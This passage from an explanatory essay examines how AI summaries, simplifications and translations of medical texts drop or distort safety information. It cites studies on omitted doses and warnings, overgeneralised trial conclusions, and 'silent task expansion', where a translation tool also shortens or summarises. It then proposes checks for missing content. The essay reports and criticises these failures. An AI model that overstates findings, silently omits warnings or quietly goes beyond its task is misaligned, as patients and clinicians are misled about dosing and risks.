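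Three intensive-care pharmacists then compared the texts. At least one of them found an omission in 30 of the 153 subsections, a change of meaning in 18 and an addition in 7. Some subsections had lost all their contents. Elsewhere, "hypotension" (low blood pressure) had become "hypertension" (high blood pressure), or "mg/mL" had become "mg".

The similarity scores were little help in detecting this. The guideline for amiodarone, a heart drug, scored 0.95 but was one of four in which the pharmacists found the most differences. The guidelines for paracetamol and levetiracetam scored lower, at 0.94 and 0.92, but the pharmacists found nothing wrong with either. A similarity score covers the whole text, so one missing line about a dose barely affects it.

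The prompt had also instructed GPT-4 to keep the similarity above 0.9. GPT-4 can't calculate this score, and the researchers only hoped the instruction would make it more careful. The pharmacists still preferred the new versions more often than the old ones, partly because they were shorter, but noted that some of that brevity came from leaving information out.

### When a claim outgrows its evidence

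A summary can state a study's main finding but omit the qualifications that make it accurate. Suppose a trial reports that "38 of 50 patients had less back pain after four weeks". The summary "The tablets relieve back pain" omits the number of patients and the four-week period. The summary "People with back pain should take the tablets" turns the result into advice.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for generalised conclusions. It counted a conclusion as generalised if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category, described results in the present tense, or recommended an action. One trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. Llama's summary called the drug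 an effective and safe treatment for young people with type 2 diabetes, and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one when the prompt was a simple request and when it told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
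|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Three of these four models did worse when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a statistical comparison of the prompts, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Asgari and colleagues similarly found that notes written with a prompt describing every decision as "life or death" had more major omissions than notes written with a later prompt, which dropped that phrase and listed the details to keep.

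Peters and Chin-Yee report that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, and they recommend Claude for this task. The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest version they tested, is weaker than that suggests. It generalised in 40 of 100 summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 in 41, yet only ChatGPT-4.5's result was statistically significant. With one summary per abstract, the test could easily miss a real difference.

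Three models and the expert writers of *NEJM Journal Watch*, a medical digest, summarised the same 100 articles. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the models' summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion as the experts' did. None of the three models was a Claude model.

Many of the changes that the study counted would do no harm. Turning "reduced" into "reduces" can be reasonable when the evidence is strong, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. The models they tested are also old by now. The researchers suggest that the changes may occur because the people who rate replies during training prefer confident, widely applicable answers to precise, qualified ones, but they did not test this explanation.

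### What fluent translation hides

A translation can read smoothly and still leave out a dose. In *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, a review of recent research, Briva-Iglesias (2026) lists clinically important omissions and mistranslations hidden by fluent output among the main dangers of written translation. It is a narrative review, meaning Briva-Iglesias selected the studies by judgment, and it doesn't estimate how often such omissions occur.

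The quality of AI translation varies greatly between languages. Martos and colleagues compared AI and professional translations of discharge instructions into Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. The Spanish AI translations were the only ones shown to be no worse than the professional ones in how fully they conveyed the meaning and how serious their errors were. A hospital that tested its software only in Spanish could therefore give Somali speakers worse instructions without realising it.

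Briva-Iglesias also warns of "silent task expansion", in which a tool used for translation begins to summarise, simplify or prioritise as well. A nurse who believes the software only translates has no reason to check whether it has shortened the leaflet. The danger increases when a system works in several steps. If the translation step drops the word "not" from a warning, the leaflet reads "Take it if you have had a stomach ulcer", and a later step may turn that into a fluent recommendation.

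### Doesn't all plain language leave something out?

Medical information for patients leaves things out, and it should. A leaflet that included everything known about a tablet would run to hundreds of pages, and few patients would find the dose. *FactPICO* (2024), a study of plain-language summaries of medical trials, found a clear trade-off between simplicity and factual accuracy across three models, so some loss of accuracy may be hard to avoid.

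Much of the information lost when a system simplifies a medical text doesn't matter to patients. For *InfoLossQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) had linguistics students compare 104 abstracts of medical trials with GPT-4's simplified versions. The students recorded 1,000 losses. About a quarter were deletions, and the rest were passages made too vague. The methods sections accounted for 42% of the losses and the conclusions for only 3.5%. Few patients need methodological details such as how researchers measured the width of an artery. Other losses could mislead them. For example, one abstract reported that an exercise improved the function of an artery in the arm, but the simplified version said it improved "arm function".

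An omission tends to be harmful when the missing information would change what some reader should do and the text doesn't reveal that it is missing. A leaflet can leave out the chemistry of a tablet's coating without saying so if nobody would act differently, but it can't do the same with the ulcer warning. Japan's tsunami warnings avoid this problem even when they describe the expected waves only as "huge", because they are openly vague and their advice suits the worst case.

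The harder objection is that almost any warning would change what *somebody* should do. Suppose each extra warning lengthens the leaflet and causes 1 reader in 1,000 to miss the dose, which does that reader 100 units of harm. Including a warning then does an average of 0.1 units of harm per reader. If 1 reader in 20 has had an ulcer, and the tablets do such a reader 10 units of harm on average, leaving out the ulcer warning does 0.5 units of harm per reader, so the leaflet should include it. If the tablets are equally harmful to readers with another condition, but only 1 reader in 10,000 has it, leaving out that warning does 0.001 units of harm per reader, so the shorter leaflet is safer on average.

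So the test has to consider how many readers an omission affects and how badly. Rare conditions can share a single line, such as "If you have a rare inherited illness, show this leaflet to a pharmacist first." A chatbot can often do better than a printed leaflet, because it can ask whether the patient has had an ulcer and leave out warnings that don't apply.

Admitting an omission isn't always enough. A system that knows about the ulcer warning and has room for it should include it. A note that something is missing is useful when the system can't supply that part and the patient can get it elsewhere in time.

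### Checks that look for what is missing

Checking each sentence of a reply against a source finds invented claims. To find omissions, a checker has to go through the source and check whether each important statement appears in the reply.

The simplest method is to list the conditions that every version of the answer must keep. For the tablets, a pharmacist could list the dose, the frequency, the food instruction and the ulcer warning. A program or a person then confirms that each version includes all four with the right meaning. Searching for the word "ulcer" isn't enough, since "safe even after an ulcer" would pass. Somebody has to write these lists, and even human writers have few standards to follow. *ReLay* (2026) cites a finding that only 5.1% of leading health journals give written instructions for plain-language summaries.

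Listing what to keep also seems to help the model. Asgari and colleagues' improved prompt told the model to include exact quantities, whether the patient had any drug allergies, and all important negations, such as "no fever". It also told the model to write "unknown" when the transcript did not give the status of a problem. Over 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Several instructions changed at once, so the study can't show which helped. Adding a step to extract the facts before writing the note made the results worse, with 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations.

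Where no list exists, software can compare the whole text with its source. *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI* (2025) describes a system that simplifies a biomedical text, looks for missing terms, and restores them in a rewrite. The paper measures success by similarity to the original, assuming that a more similar text is more complete. The amiodarone guideline is a good reason to doubt that assumption for safety warnings.

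Human reviewers miss omissions too. In the study of injectable medicines, all three pharmacists agreed on only 8 of the 30 subsections with an omission, and only one pharmacist reported the omission in 14 of them. Each pharmacist flagged 18 of the 30 on average, so if all 30 omissions were real, a single reviewer would have missed about 40% of them.

When a system can't supply part of an answer, it should leave a visible gap, like the blanks in the flood alert. Briva-Iglesias recommends that translation tools highlight terms they could not resolve and flag uncertainty about medicines, doses, negation and times. A tool could print "stomach ulcer" in the original language with a mark beside it, so a pharmacist can explain it. Trienes and colleagues propose adding short questions and answers that restore what a simplified text lost, such as how much of a drug the patients in a trial received.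 The models they tested wrote reasonable questions but could not reliably find the missing information, so for now a person would have to identify what was lost.

Tests with readers should ask what people would do. Researchers could have volunteers read the simplified leaflet, imagine that they once had an ulcer, and say whether they would take the tablet. If a reader calls the leaflet very clear but answers yes, it has failed to convey the warning about ulcers. Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi cite an earlier study in which guidelines revised after this kind of user testing led to 2.5 times as many error-free injections and infusions.

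Evaluators need a different test when a chatbot answers an easier question than the one it was asked, because there may be no source text to compare the answer with. They can ask the same question twice, once as a patient who has had an ulcer and once as a patient who hasn't. If both answers are "one tablet twice a day with food", the chatbot has ignored the ulcer history, which was the part that mattered.

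Most of these checks assume that an institution prepares the text before patients see it. In the journal letter *Who Reviews the Rewrite?*, Dave (2026) points out that nobody can assume expert review when patients paste a leaflet into a chatbot themselves. Here the chatbot has the full leaflet, so its operator could use a second program to find warnings missing from the reply and add them before the patient sees the reply.
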